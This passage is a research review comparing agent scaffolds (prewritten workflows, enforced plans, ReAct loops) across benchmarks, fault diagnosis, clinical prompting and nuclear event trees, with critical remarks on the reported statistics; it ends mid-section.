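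When a customer changes her mind, the model may not act on her latest wish, even with the whole conversation in its prompt. *Lost with a Map* (2026) examined eight models and found that the old and new versions of a requirement can both keep influencing what a model does. A program that stores only the current value of each detail could avoid this if it recognises the change.

Newer benchmarks test such behaviour more systematically. *AgentChangeBench* (2025) has 315 banking, airline and retail tasks in which the simulated customer changes goal partway through, often saying so. *Beyond Ideal Instruction* (2026) keeps the task the same but rewrites the customer's messages, for example by burying the request in irrelevant detail. Running an orchestrator and a whole-flowchart prompt on both the original and the rewritten messages would show which handles a difficult customer better.

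## Workflows and plans written before execution

Many operational tasks involve no conversation. A form arrives, and the system looks up some records, applies a rule and changes other records. For such tasks, an expert can write the whole procedure as code before a case arrives, or a model can write it as a complete workflow without having seen any cases. The model can also draft a plan for each case and carry it out itself, using tools. The choice affects how well the system can adapt once it is running and how often it has to call a model.

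### One return, handled three ways

Suppose a shop's system fetches the order for each returned item and checks the date. If the customer sent the item back within 30 days, the system issues a refund and emails the customer. Otherwise, it opens a ticket for a member of staff. One return is in time, but the refund function fails with an error because the customer's card has expired.

If an expert has written the workflow, ordinary code compares the date with the 30-day limit and calls the refund function. The code also specifies what to do after an error, such as opening a ticket and holding back the email, so it can handle the expired card if the expert planned for failed refunds. A model does only small jobs, such as reading the customer's note to find out which item is being returned.

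If a model writes the workflow, it receives the written procedure and descriptions of the functions, but no actual orders. It produces a similar program, with references such as "the delivery date from step 1". The program then processes every return without calling the model again. If the model left out the branch for failed refunds, the program will mishandle every refund to an expired card in the same way. If it got the name of the date field wrong, ordinary returns will fail too.

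A model that plans each case as it comes might write "fetch order, check date, refund, email" and then call the functions one by one, reading each result. If the card has expired, the model can open a ticket, even though its plan had no such step. But it can also depart from the plan in harmful ways, such as skipping the date check.

### Workflows that an expert writes as code

In *Blueprint First, Model Second*, Qiu, Ye and colleagues (2025) tested an expert-written program, which they call a blueprint, on the TravelPlanner benchmark, where a system has to search for transport, hotels and restaurants and write an itinerary. The itinerary passes only if it meets every common-sense rule, such as ending in the home city, and every requirement in the user's request, such as a budget.

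With Claude Sonnet 4, the blueprint passed 35.56% of tasks. ATLAS, a Google system in which several agents share the work, passed 18.00% with the same model, and a ReAct loop passed 10.40%. The improvement came from the common-sense rules, all of which the blueprint's itineraries met 54.4% of the time, compared with 31.0% for ATLAS. To avoid repeated restaurants, for example, the program removes those already in the itinerary before the model chooses the next one. The blueprint's itineraries met all the user's requirements slightly less often than those from ATLAS (38.9% against 42.0%).

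The blueprint contained a lot of expert knowledge. It encoded eight common-sense rules and five kinds of user requirement, the same 13 checks that the benchmark's scoring program applies. Its designers also decided the order of the choices, what the program should keep track of, and which lookups to combine into a single function. A company automating its own procedure can reasonably do all this because it knows its own rules. On a benchmark, however, a system with the scoring checks built in has an advantage over one without them.

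To test whether enforcing the rules matters beyond stating them, Qiu and colleagues put the same 13 rules into the other systems' prompts and ran 100 tasks. The blueprint scored 37.2, ATLAS 24.5 and ReAct 17.0. This suggests that enforcing rules in code helps more than stating them in a prompt, as other comparisons of advisory and enforced constraints have found. However, it is unclear what these scores measure. Qiu and colleagues describe them as the average share of rules satisfied, but by that measure ATLAS would have scored about 64 in the main experiment, when its prompt did not include the extra rules.

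The main figures also have problems. Qiu and colleagues report them as results on 1,000 test tasks, but the blueprint's three pass rates are exactly 64, 98 and 70 out of 180, the size of TravelPlanner's separate validation set. The ATLAS figures don't match whole numbers of tasks out of 180, so the two systems may have been tested on different tasks. The paper also counts only 11 broken common-sense rules across all the blueprint's itineraries, which is impossible if 45.6% of the itineraries broke at least one. A gap of nearly 18 points is too large to be chance, but its exact size is doubtful. The gap also depends on the model. With Gemini 2.5 Pro, the blueprint passed 40% of tasks and ATLAS 35%.

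Blueprints help less when nobody knows the procedure in advance. On ALFWorld, which simulates household chores that follow a few fixed patterns, the blueprint completed 130 of 134 tasks and ReAct completed 122. On 30 simulated science experiments, the blueprint completed 17 and ReAct completed 13. Both failed on the plant-growing and genetics experiments, where the system had to discover something that nobody could have written into a fixed procedure beforehand.

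Someone also has to write the code. One blueprint for handling leave requests took 87 lines, and two for diagnosing software faults took about 300 each. Of 53 workflows that people at Alibaba wrote with a model's help, more than 90% passed a trial run and a review within five rounds of dialogue. Some of the rest had contradictory business rules, which their owners had to resolve first. Such a contradiction might have gone unnoticed in a prompt until a case exposed it.

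### Workflows that a model writes in advance

A model can do much of this work for the expert. *Compiled AI* (2026) defines a strict version, in which the model runs once to write the business logic and the result must pass security, syntax, execution and accuracy checks before deployment. Ordinary code then controls the workflow.

*AgentOrch* (October 2026), by Liu, Huang and colleagues, examines how much accuracy is lost when a model writes the workflow in advance instead of deciding each step as it goes. They took 650 automated procedures from Workato, a workflow software company, and wrote a standard operating procedure (SOP) for each. They then created 3,220 cases, about five per SOP, which varied the inputs and branches and sometimes included a deliberate tool failure. In one condition, the model wrote a complete workflow for each SOP, and the same workflow ran on all its cases. In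 the other, the model handled each case separately, choosing one tool call at a time and reading the result before choosing the next. Both conditions used the same 64 tools in a simulated environment.

The main measure gives equal weight to the procedure and its effects:

orchestration accuracy = (trace accuracy + side-effect accuracy) / 2

Side-effect accuracy is 1 if the run made all the required changes to records and no others, and 0 otherwise. Trace accuracy is the share of five checks that the run passed: the right tools, the right order, no unexpected failures, the right arguments and the right branch. A run passes the check for unexpected failures only if it also used the right tools in the right order. If a workflow at the shop emailed the customer before issuing the refund but did everything else correctly, it would fail the checks for order and unexpected failures. Its trace accuracy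 would be 0.6 and its orchestration accuracy 0.8.

A second measure, final accuracy, ignores the route. It counts a case as correct only if both the changes to records and the final output are right. The table gives both measures for four models:

| Model | Orchestration accuracy: prewritten | Step by step | Gap | Final accuracy: prewritten | Step by step | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 10.11% | 50.78% | 40.67 | 4.32% | 30.06% | 25.74 |
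| GPT-4o | 28.09% | 50.12% | 22.03 | 10.34% | 29.13% | 18.79 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 46.44% | 63.52% | 17.08 | 23.54% | 47.14% | 23.60 |
| Claude Opus 5 with reasoning | 59.88% | 68.41% | 8.53 | 32.33% | 55.31% | 22.98 |

Every model Liu and colleagues tested was more accurate when deciding step by step than with a prewritten workflow. The gap in orchestration accuracy was 79% smaller for Claude Opus 5 with reasoning than for GPT-3.5 Turbo, but the gap in final accuracy was almost the same. Most of the difference between the two measures comes from the final output. For Opus 5 with reasoning, prewritten workflows made the right changes to records in 64% of cases, compared with 75% step by step, but returned the right output in 48%, compared with about 78%. A company that only needs the records updated would lose much less accuracy by using a prewritten workflow than one that also relies on the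 output.

The gap in orchestration accuracy has not narrowed steadily across model versions either. It was smaller in newer versions of GPT and Qwen than in older ones, but larger in newer versions of Gemma, Llama and GLM. Switching on reasoning raised the accuracy of prewritten workflows for four models and lowered it for four others.

### Inputs, errors and repairs

The comparison is confounded because only the step-by-step model sees the inputs of each case. To test the effect of this, Liu and colleagues showed six models the inputs before they wrote their workflows. Average accuracy fell by 0.18 points, so seeing the inputs alone does not explain the gap. The step-by-step model also reads the result of each call and decides what to do next, and the experiment could not separate these two advantages.

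Many prewritten workflows did not run. With GLM-5.2, 61% of cases produced nothing that could be scored, compared with 19% for Claude Opus 5 and 6% for Opus 5 with reasoning. When models worked step by step, the figure was nearly always below 1%. Typical mistakes were wrong arguments and references to results that earlier steps did not provide. A model working step by step can copy a value from a result it has already received, but a model writing the workflow in advance has to specify where the value will come from.

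Longer procedures offer more chances for such mistakes. Averaged over 31 models, the gap was 26 points for SOPs with one or two tool calls and 38 points for those with six or more, while step-by-step accuracy hardly changed with length. Deliberate tool failures made less difference. The gap was 36.5 points in cases with them and 32.2 points in cases without.

Liu and colleagues tried three ways to improve the prewritten workflows:

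- **Building in increments.** The model added one step at a time, and a program accepted it or returned an error. The model still saw no inputs or results. Accuracy rose by 9.98 points on average across six models, but individual changes ranged from +24.5 to −6.9.
- **Revising after execution.** The system ran the workflow, showed the model what had happened and asked for a new version, up to three times. All eight models improved, by 6.18 points on average. When the feedback came from only two cases per SOP, accuracy on the remaining cases rose by 6.13 points, so the models had not just fitted their workflows to the cases they saw.
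- **Training on complete workflows.** Five models trained on 3,000 other Workato procedures improved by 12.18 points on average. This figure uses the better of two training methods for each model, which makes it slightly generous.

Most of the gain from revision came from repairing workflows that could not run. In three models studied more closely, revising from a checking program's error messages achieved about three-quarters of the gain without running the workflows. This is useful because trial runs on live systems could send real messages and change real records.

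These methods narrowed the gap but did not close it. For example, Qwen3.8-27B's score rose from 28.6% to 42.0% after training, but the untrained model scored 53.3% when working step by step.

### When a prewritten workflow pays off

The main advantage of writing a workflow in advance is that it takes fewer model calls and output tokens. Across three models, working step by step took about 23 times as many calls and produced 3.6 times as many output tokens. The ratio of calls depends on how often the company reuses each workflow. Claude Opus 5 with reasoning needed one call to write a workflow and about 3.7 calls to handle a case step by step. With about five cases per SOP, working step by step therefore took roughly 18 times as many calls. With 1,000 cases, it would take about 3,700 times as many.

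Token savings start later because a complete workflow is long. Opus 5 with reasoning wrote about 1,400 tokens per workflow and 400 per case when it worked step by step, so using a workflow would take fewer tokens in total from the fourth case onwards. Liu and colleagues estimated these figures from the text they saved, which may leave out the model's hidden reasoning.

A prewritten workflow also makes behaviour more consistent, because the same program runs every time. However, it repeats any mistake until someone notices. A company with thousands of similar cases can afford to have a person check and test the workflow first. For a procedure run twice a year, letting the model work step by step is probably cheaper and more accurate.

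Some systems try to make fewer model calls while still adapting to results. In *AgentPRO*, Ren and Wang (2026) note that a program may need a value to carry out an action even when the model doesn't. To issue a refund, for instance, the program needs the payment reference from the order, but the model can write the order lookup and the refund together and let the program pass the reference between them. Their system combines such steps into fewer model calls and revises the grouping as results come in. The error from the expired card would still have to go back to the model if the plan didn't cover it.

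### Plans that the model carries out itself

A plan that a model writes and keeps in its prompt is advisory, and models often depart from it. In *Do LLM Agents Execute the Plans They Declare?* (2026), Oota, Herrera and colleagues had three models write plans and then work in a ReAct loop. On tests of household chores, web browsing and software repair, between 12% and 45% of runs carried out the planned steps in order, depending on the model and the test. A second web test had higher rates. The figures are rough, because the program that checked the runs agreed only modestly with human annotators, who agreed with each other about as modestly. Still, models followed longer plans much less often.

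The researchers compared this with programs that enforced a plan in various ways. These are the success rates of DeepSeek-V4-Flash on ALFWorld and on SWE-bench Verified, which consists of real software bugs:

| Method | ALFWorld | SWE-bench Verified |
|---|---|---|
| No plan | 44.0% | 38.4% |
| Plan in the prompt | 48.0% | 36.0% |
| Enforced plan, never revised | 55.6% | 37.2% |
| Enforced plan, revised as results came in | 63.3% | 39.5% |
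| Subgoals handed to separate workers | 84.0% | 44.2% |
| Several plans tried, best result kept | 91.8% | 40.0% |

Enforcing the plan clearly helped with household chores, but in software repair only the version with subgoals did much better than working without a plan. Trying several plans also gives the system more attempts. When Oota and colleagues allowed the version with subgoals three retries on ALFWorld, it reached 96.3%.

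Revising the plan during execution beat keeping the original plan in seven of the twelve combinations of three models and four tests. On ALFWorld, a judge model's ratings of the plans had almost no correlation with whether the task succeeded (at most 0.18).

### Three scaffolds on the same questions

In *Scaffold Effects on GAIA*, Starace (2026) tested a similar choice on proprietary models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI. Starace registered the predictions and methods before collecting data, which makes it harder to choose a favourable analysis afterwards. Five models attempted 139 GAIA questions three times each. The questions require web searches, file reading and several steps of reasoning.

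Each model used three scaffolds. The first was a ReAct loop. In the second, a planner proposed steps, an actor carried them out, and a rater decided whether the answer was good enough or the work should continue. In the third, a planner wrote a complete plan without using tools, and an executor then followed it. The same model played every role within a scaffold.

These are the shares of correct answers on the 86 harder questions, leaving out runs that ended because of a software fault at Anthropic:

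| Model | ReAct | Planner, actor and rater | Planner, then executor | Largest difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 31.4% | 50.7% | 24.5% | 26.2 points |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 52.3% | 74.4% | 71.0% | 22.1 points |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 55.8% | 83.7% | 82.4% | 27.9 points |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 69.4% | 75.2% | 86.0% | 16.7 points |
| GPT-5.5 | 76.4% | 77.9% | 82.2% | 5.8 points |

Starace had predicted that more capable models would depend less on the scaffold. On the 53 easier questions, the largest difference shrank from 25 points for Haiku to 13 for Sonnet and 3 for Opus. On the harder questions it did not shrink, and Opus, the most capable of the three models, had the largest difference of all.

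The 28-point difference for Opus is probably an overestimate. The software fault ended about a fifth of its harder runs with the two planning scaffolds and none with ReAct. If those runs count as wrong answers, the largest difference falls to 14 points. The fault occurred when a model tried to open a web address that had dropped out of its context. This is more likely in long runs, which may have been on harder questions, so the true difference may lie between 14 and 28 points. Of the 6,255 planned runs, 5,907 finished, and every missing run was from an Anthropic model.

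The scaffolds also had different tools. ReAct used a web browser, while the two planning scaffolds shared a search function and a text editor, so any comparison with ReAct reflects the tools as well as the planning. The two planning scaffolds can be compared more fairly with each other. Compared with the version with a rater, writing the whole plan in advance raised Gemini's score by 11 points but lowered Haiku's by 26. The other three models' scores changed by less than five points.

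Another limit is that Starace switched reasoning off for every model to control costs. A separate planner may add less when the model already plans in its own reasoning, so the differences could be smaller in normal use.

Adding structure did not generally raise the cost. Gemini with a plan written in advance was the most accurate combination on the harder questions and also the cheapest, at $0.23 per correct answer. Sonnet with a planner, actor and rater was the most expensive, at $1.20, though that figure includes spending on runs that the fault ended.

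### Scores that belong to a model and its scaffold

These results mean that a benchmark score measures a model together with its scaffold. If one developer tests Opus with a ReAct loop and another tests GPT-5.5 with a planner, the difference between their scores is weak evidence of a difference between the models. On the harder GAIA questions, GPT-5.5 leads Opus by 26 points in that comparison, but the two are level when both write the whole plan in advance.

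Other benchmarks show similar effects. *Stop Comparing LLM Agents Without Disclosing the Harness* (2026) notes that Claude Opus 4.5 scored 45.9% on the programming benchmark SWE-bench Pro with a standard scaffold and 55.4% with Anthropic's own Claude Code. *The Double Measurement Confound in Agent Benchmarks* (2026) describes a test on τ-bench's retail tasks that varied only the scaffold setting. ReAct was the worst setting for all three models. GPT-4o's success rate ranged from 40.0% to 66.7%, but the test had only 15 tasks, so this is a difference of four tasks.

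Scaffolds can also change safety scores. *Safety Under Scaffolding* (2026) reports drops of up to 37.8 points on TruthfulQA, which tests whether models repeat common misconceptions. According to Starace, the study found only small effects when the question format stayed the same, so some of the change may come from how a scaffold presents the question.

The scaffold does not always matter this much. In *SWE-Bench Pro V2*, Dan, Da and colleagues (October 2026) ran each of three open models with three scaffolds on 642 repaired programming tasks. Between scaffolds, GLM-5.3's score varied by 0.9 points, Kimi K3's by 1.7 and Inkling's by 7.5. The scaffold explained 0.3% of the variation in success, the model 2.7% and the task 32%.

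The effect in this test was small partly because GLM-5.3 and Kimi K3 solved over 95% of the tasks, which left little room for improvement, and partly because the scaffolds differed mainly in the tools they offered. None imposed a fixed workflow. The survey *From Question Answering to Task Completion* (2026) found that SWE-bench scores varied by 20 points between scaffolds for Claude 3.5 Sonnet but by only about 4 for Claude Opus 4 and 4.5. A similar ceiling may explain the difference.

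Scaffolds that give similar accuracy can use different numbers of tokens. Kimi K3 used 1.3 million tokens per solved task with one scaffold and 2.6 million with another. Dan and colleagues therefore report results separately for each combination of model, reasoning setting and scaffold.

An operator would probably do better to use one scaffold throughout than to choose one for each task. It can try two or three on a sample of its own cases and keep the one that works best with its model. *Life After Benchmark Saturation* (2026) calculates that a perfect choice for each task would give Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.4 a score of 100% on CORE-Bench, which tests whether agents can reproduce published research. But this calculation picks the best result afterwards, which also gives the model several attempts. On three of their four tests, Oota and colleagues found that a perfect choice of planning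 method had almost no advantage over retrying the best single method three times. Their models were also poor at choosing a method in advance.

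## Evidence from fault diagnosis, medicine and emergency response

Fixed steps have not consistently helped language models in these fields, even though computer engineers, physicians and nuclear plant operators already work from written procedures. In fault diagnosis, a large recent comparison found that agents that chose their own steps beat agents with built-in procedures. In medicine, the benefit of prescribed reasoning varied with the model and the condition. A study of nuclear emergencies reports accuracy of up to 100%, but that figure comes from three test cases.

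### From an engineer's procedure to code

Many websites run as microservices, small programs that call one another. When one fails, errors often appear in others that depend on it. An engineer has to find the root cause using metrics (such as processor load), logs, and traces that record which service called which.

Pei, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Flow-of-Action*, describe a system that builds engineers' SOPs into this search. The agent's prompt sets out the following sequence:

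1. **Match.** A tool compares the description of the fault with the names of the stored SOPs. If none is close enough, a model writes a new one, using existing SOPs as examples.
2. **Translate.** A model turns the SOP into a program.
3. **Run.** The program carries out all the steps in one go. If it contains an error, the model rewrites it.
4. **Compare.** Another tool finds past incidents with similar results, and a helper agent suggests a type of fault. This can lead to a more specific SOP, for instance from network problems in general to a broken connection.

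A second helper judges after each round whether the agent has found the cause.

The main agent can depart from the sequence. Before each action, another helper proposes about five options, and a rule adds the next step of the sequence to the list. The steps inside an SOP are enforced, because once the agent launches the program, it runs from start to finish.

To test the system, Pei and colleagues injected 90 faults of nine types into Online Boutique, a demonstration shop from Google. Each method could name up to three causes. They scored the location and the type of the fault separately:

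score = (right answers − 0.1 × wrong answers) / number of true causes

A method that named three suspects, one of them correct, would therefore score 0.8 on that case. These are the results with GPT-4 Turbo:

| Method | Location | Type of fault | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| ReAct loop | 47.67% | 23.33% | 35.50% |
| Flow-of-Action | 70.89% | 57.12% | 64.01% |

The headline figure of 64.01% is therefore an average of two scores and not the share of faults the system diagnosed correctly.

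The ReAct agent apparently had no SOPs. When Pei and colleagues removed the SOPs from their own system, running on GPT-3.5, its average fell from 54.06% to 15.39%. They describe this version as essentially ReAct, so much of their system's advantage probably came from the engineers' knowledge in the SOPs. But that knowledge did not help much without instructions for using it. The system scored only 27.50% when they kept the SOPs but deleted the sequence from the prompts.

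### Simple scaffolds on 90 public cases

In *Free to Look, Free to Reason* (October 2026), Bi, Zhang and colleagues reported that simple scaffolds diagnosed faults better than Flow-of-Action and four other published agents. They screened 542 cases from eight public datasets, rejected those with problems such as contradictory labels or no visible evidence of the fault, and selected 90 of the remaining 348. The cases cover nine computer systems.

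They tested three scaffolds that prescribe none of the model's calls:

- In the single-call version, a program selects the metrics, logs and events that changed during the fault, and the model answers from those.
- The query agent is a ReAct loop in which the model writes its own database queries.
- Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, writes and runs its own analysis code.

The published agents have built-in procedures, stages or roles. Bi and colleagues ran two of them from released code and rebuilt the other three, including Flow-of-Action, from the papers. The table shows how often each method's first answer was a true root cause:

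| Method | GPT-6 Luna | Claude Haiku 5.5 | DeepSeek V4.1 Flash |
|---|---|---|---|
| Codex | 68.9% | not run | 85.6% |
| Query agent | 68.5% | 71.1% | 78.9% |
| Single call | 60.4% | 60.0% | 75.6% |
| Flow-of-Action | 54.4% | 46.7% | 58.9% |
| RCAgent | 54.4% | 43.3% | 50.0% |
| RCA-Agent | 32.2% | 34.4% | 63.3% |
| DecompRCA | 24.4% | 28.9% | 32.2% |
| mABC | 11.1% | 20.0% | not run |

The best of seven statistical and causal methods that use no language model scored 38.9%, and random guessing scored 5.5%. The query agent and Codex beat the best published agent by 14 to 24 points on every model where the comparison was possible, and these leads are too large to be due to chance. The single call's lead of about six points on Luna could be due to chance.

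Bi and colleagues also tested the simple scaffolds with three other models. GPT-6.1 Sol and GPT-6 Astra both reached about 87% with Codex. MiMo-V2.6-Pro reached 74.4%, partly because it left some cases unfinished.

One case shows how a fixed procedure can miss the cause. A fault cut off a shop's inventory service, so the shopping cart's calls to it failed. The cart produced errors, while the inventory service only stopped receiving requests. In the cart's logs, a message about refused connections to inventory appeared 43 times before the fault and 609 times during it. All three simple scaffolds identified the inventory service as the cause. Flow-of-Action matched the incident to a general SOP with no step for reading logs, and after one round it named the cart.

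Simple scaffolds did not always give consistent results. Over three runs with Luna, the query agent and Codex each had mixed results on about a third of the cases, solving them in some runs but not in others. Codex's accuracy ranged from 62% to 76%. With the stronger Sol, results varied on only 7–8% of cases. Bi and colleagues did not repeat the runs of the published agents, so their study cannot show whether built-in procedures make diagnoses more repeatable.

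### Why the two studies disagree

One possible reason is that the studies used different models. Pei and colleagues used GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 Turbo, while all the models in the later study date from 2026. In both studies, the freer agents gained more from a better model than Flow-of-Action did. Moving from GPT-3.5 to GPT-4 Turbo added 16 points to ReAct's score and 10 to Flow-of-Action's. Moving from Luna to DeepSeek Flash added 17 points for Codex, 10 for the query agent and less than 5 for Flow-of-Action. Fixed steps may help a weak model and hold back a strong one, as Schabert and Peters also found with some procedures. But RCA-Agent, which also has a built-in procedure, gained 31 points from the move from Luna to DeepSeek Flash. Nobody has tried the older models in the new scaffolds either.

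The baseline also changed. The query agent and the 2025 ReAct agent are both ReAct loops, free to choose their next action, so this freedom cannot explain why the query agent did so much better. The query agent could run any query on the raw data, whereas the earlier agent seems to have relied on ready-made tools, such as one that reports whether a metric is abnormal.

The task was harder for Flow-of-Action because it lacked an important clue. In the original paper's worked example, the alert includes the words "Network Issue", which point to the right SOP. Bi and colleagues withheld the type of fault from every method because it would reveal part of the answer. As a result, Luna fell back on the general SOP in 69 of the 90 cases. Flash did so in only 33, yet Flow-of-Action scored just 4.5 points higher with Flash than with Luna, so poor matching is unlikely to be the whole explanation. Bi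 and colleagues also wrote the 12 SOPs themselves, modelling them on the paper's examples, and only four involved reading logs. A company's own procedures might fit its faults better.

The choice of computer systems probably matters less. Three of the datasets use Online Boutique, the shop from the original test, and two of those include no other application, though one of the two adds a database called TiDB. Averaged over the three models, Flow-of-Action solved about 24% of the 15 cases from these two datasets, and the query agent solved about 51%. In an exception to this pattern, Flow-of-Action scored 72.2% on the 12 cases from a dataset called RCA-100, ahead of Codex at 66.7%.

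The most likely explanation is a combination of more capable models, direct access to the data and the loss of the hint about the type of fault, but the study cannot separate their effects. It also does not prove that built-in steps caused the lower accuracy, since the published agents that had a larger share of their calls fixed in advance were not always less accurate. Removing the built-in steps from one agent and leaving the rest unchanged, as Bi and colleagues suggest, would test this much more directly.

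Naming the right component is a large part of getting a failing website working again quickly. Bi and colleagues also measured time and cost. Sol with the query agent took 45 seconds per case, and Luna with Codex cost less than one cent. Neither study measured how quickly engineers repaired the fault or how much time they lost on a wrong answer.

### Procedures that the agent can pass over

Bi and colleagues also propose offering procedures to the model as optional guidance. Tencent, a Chinese technology company, already does something similar in an assistant for its data platform, as *SiriusHelper* (Shen, Liu and colleagues, 2026) describes. For specialised faults, the agent decides at each step whether to call a tool, search for more information or answer. It starts with the SOPs and, if none fits, can move on to internal documents, the web and what the model learned in training.

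Shen and colleagues tested the agent on 100 difficult support requests. It found the cause in 73 with the SOPs and 63 without them, but removing the SOPs again changes the information as well as the structure. When they kept all the sources but removed the order of priority, it found the cause in 67. This is a better test of structure, but a difference of six cases in a single run could easily be chance. The SOPs also saved time by reducing the average number of searches from 2.1 to 1.3.

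Tencent wants fewer requests to reach its support engineers, and the researchers measured this outcome. They estimate that the assistant reduced the number of support tickets by 20.8%, after allowing for growth in the platform's use. The estimate compares periods before and after the launch without a control group, so other changes may have contributed. The reduction could also include users who gave up without opening a ticket.

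### How far a clinical prompt should prescribe reasoning

Three studies that varied the prompt mainly measured whether a model's diagnosis matched a reference diagnosis, and none measured the effect on patients. Their results differed by model and by condition.

The clearest result comes from Gao, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing privacy-preserving deployable large language models for perioperative complication detection*. Their models read the records of 146 surgical patients at one hospital and 102 at another, and looked for 22 complications, such as infections and bleeding. The researchers scored them with F1, which combines precision (the share of reported complications that were real) and recall (the share of real complications that the model reported):

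F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

At first, the models filled in a JSON form with each complication and its severity. Gao and colleagues then added a "think" field, where the model had to explain its reasoning before giving the diagnosis. The field requires the model to write some reasoning but does not prescribe its content. General models improved, several with p < 0.001. Reasoning models, which already work through a problem before answering, made only small gains that were not statistically significant. When the researchers added more detailed clinical rules, such as not diagnosing acute kidney injury after a kidney transplant, most changes in F1 were not significant.

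Gao and colleagues also split the task into 22 calls, each with the patient's record and the criteria for one complication. At the second hospital, this raised F1 by 0.19 to 0.27 for four Qwen3 models with 4 to 32 billion parameters. The smallest model gained 0.256 (95% interval 0.181 to 0.336). Two reasoning models, DeepSeek R1 and QwQ 32B, did not change significantly. Gao and colleagues attribute this to the capacity of larger models, but the largest Qwen3 model improved and has about as many parameters as QwQ, so built-in reasoning may matter more than size.

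With further training, the smallest model reached an F1 of 0.64, compared with 0.69 for human experts. The split version has to process each patient's record 22 times, which is expensive with a commercial service but may be acceptable on a hospital's own computers, where the data can also stay private. F1 gives precision and recall equal weight, while a hospital may worry more about a missed complication than a false alarm. In the initial tests, the models tended to miss fewer complications than the clinicians but raised more false alarms.

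Prescribed reasoning had mixed effects in a much larger study of diabetes. *Real-world performance of open-source large language models in diabetes diagnosis* (Yang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) used hospital records from 11,329 patients to compare four prompts: a plain question, one that referred to a medical standard, one that listed criteria and one that asked for step-by-step reasoning.

Step-by-step reasoning gave the best average results for metabolic syndrome, which is diagnosed when a patient meets at least three of five criteria, such as high blood pressure and a large waist. For diabetic kidney disease, simpler prompts generally did better. The best F1 for any combination of model and prompt was 0.650 for metabolic syndrome (95% interval 0.638 to 0.660) and 0.570 for kidney disease (0.556 to 0.583).

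Part of the problem was that 64% of the records lacked the urine measurement usually used to diagnose kidney disease, and a list of steps cannot supply a missing measurement.

Yang and colleagues then had DeepSeek-R1 list the criteria it had found along with its diagnosis. The model still misclassified 49.8% of the cases where it counted at least three criteria for metabolic syndrome, and it wrongly gave a positive diagnosis in 21.9% of those where it found fewer than three. The researchers conclude that the model often failed to apply the rule to its own findings. If so, a designer could have the model extract the criteria and let ordinary code count them.

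However, the reference diagnoses may explain some of these errors. They came from a keyword search of what physicians had written, not from applying the five criteria. Every patient in the study had diabetes, which meets one criterion. If a patient met two more criteria but the physician had not recorded metabolic syndrome, a model that followed the rule correctly would be marked wrong. The published figures do not separate these cases from failures to follow the rule.

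Models did much better at identifying the type of diabetes, and the plain question gave the best average result. With that question, DeepSeek-V3 was right 95.2% of the time, but always answering "type 2" would have been right 90.5% of the time. The model mistook 61% of gestational diabetes cases for type 2. Step-by-step prompts helped it recognise more of the rare types.

The evidence from oral diagnosis is too weak to show whether prescribed reasoning helps. In *Prompt-dependent performance of multimodal AI model in oral diagnosis*, Hassanein, Ahmed and colleagues (2025) gave Gemini 2.5 Pro photographs and short histories of a reported 300 lesions, each diagnosed by biopsy. The model was right 49% of the time with a direct prompt, 55% when told to reason step by step, and 49% when told to criticise and revise its first answer. Two specialists, whose estimates the researchers combined, scored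 61%. The overall test found no significant difference (p = 0.41).

The 95% interval for the benefit of step-by-step reasoning over a direct answer runs from a loss of 11 percentage points to a gain of 24, so this null result does not show that the prompts work equally well. The statistics also seem inconsistent with the stated sample of 300. Hassanein and colleagues report that only step-by-step reasoning was right in four cases and only the direct prompt was right in two. A net difference of two cases would be six percentage points in a sample of about 33.

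### Explanations for physicians to check

In many hospitals, a physician would make the final decision, so the form of the model's output also has to suit a human reader. Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues (2026) tested different forms of output with 101 radiologists in the United States in *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy*. Each radiologist diagnosed the same 20 cases from a short description and at least one scan. The researchers randomly assigned the radiologists to work without help or with one of three kinds of advice from GPT-4: a diagnosis with little or no explanation, a list of five possible diagnoses with short justifications, or a step-by-step argument for one diagnosis.

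| Advice | GPT-4's own accuracy | Radiologists' gain over no help (95% interval) | How often they followed wrong advice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diagnosis only | 75% | 5.0 points (−1.8 to 11.8) | 25–31% |
| Five possibilities | 65% for its first choice | 2.5 points (−4.0 to 9.0) | 63–80% |
| Step-by-step argument | 80% | 12.2 points (5.3 to 19.2) | 30% |

The ranges in the last column depend on whether the explanation was correct. Only the step-by-step argument clearly improved on working without help. The list is more structured and resembles normal clinical practice, but radiologists given the list often accepted its first suggestion even when it was wrong. Spitzer and colleagues suggest that a list of five may look complete and discourage physicians from thinking of other possibilities.

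They also argue that seeing the reasoning helps radiologists catch the model's mistakes. Radiologists did reject wrong advice more often when shown the reasoning than when shown the list, but only about as often as when shown a diagnosis alone. These rates are uncertain because GPT-4 was wrong in only four to seven cases per format.

Part of the benefit may come from better advice, since GPT-4 was right more often when it reasoned step by step. The benefit remained when the researchers adjusted for whether the advice was correct. It disappeared when they looked only at cases where all three formats were right or all three were wrong, but this excluded some of the cases where advice could make the most difference.

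Unlike the three studies of prompts, this experiment measured the physician's decision, which is closer to what a hospital wants. It did not measure harm to patients, and the radiologists worked on selected cases outside their normal routine. GPT-4 alone was more accurate than any of the groups it advised, so even with the best format, the radiologists did not make full use of its advice.

### Event trees for nuclear emergencies

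An event tree starts with an accident and branches according to whether each safety system works. In a simplified example from Xiao, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *A Novel Task-Driven Method with Evolvable Interactive Agents Using Event Trees*, a nuclear reactor loses a large amount of coolant. The core avoids meltdown only if the safety injection system and the containment spray both work. If the accident happens λ times a year, and the systems work independently with probabilities P₁ and P₂, then:

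| Safety injection | Containment spray | Result | Frequency per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Works | Works | No meltdown | λ × P₁ × P₂ |
| Works | Fails | Meltdown | λ × P₁ × (1 − P₂) |
| Fails | Makes no difference | Meltdown | λ × (1 − P₁) |

The paper also multiplies the last frequency by 1 − P₂, but that must be a mistake, since the three frequencies would then not add up to λ.

Xiao and colleagues use the tree to divide emergency advice into three tasks. A model first lists the more specific forms the accident could take. It then lists, in order, the events that decide how the accident develops, such as reactor shutdown and the start of safety injection. Finally, it recommends actions for the operators. Each task receives the results of the earlier ones.

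For each task, one agent answers and another checks the answer. During training, the first agent keeps trying until the checker accepts its answer. The system stores right and wrong answers separately. For a new accident, it adds the most similar example of each kind to the prompt.

The researchers compared this with chain-of-thought and with a prompt that described the agent's role in detail. The table shows how many test cases GPT-4o got right, first without and then with stated reasons:

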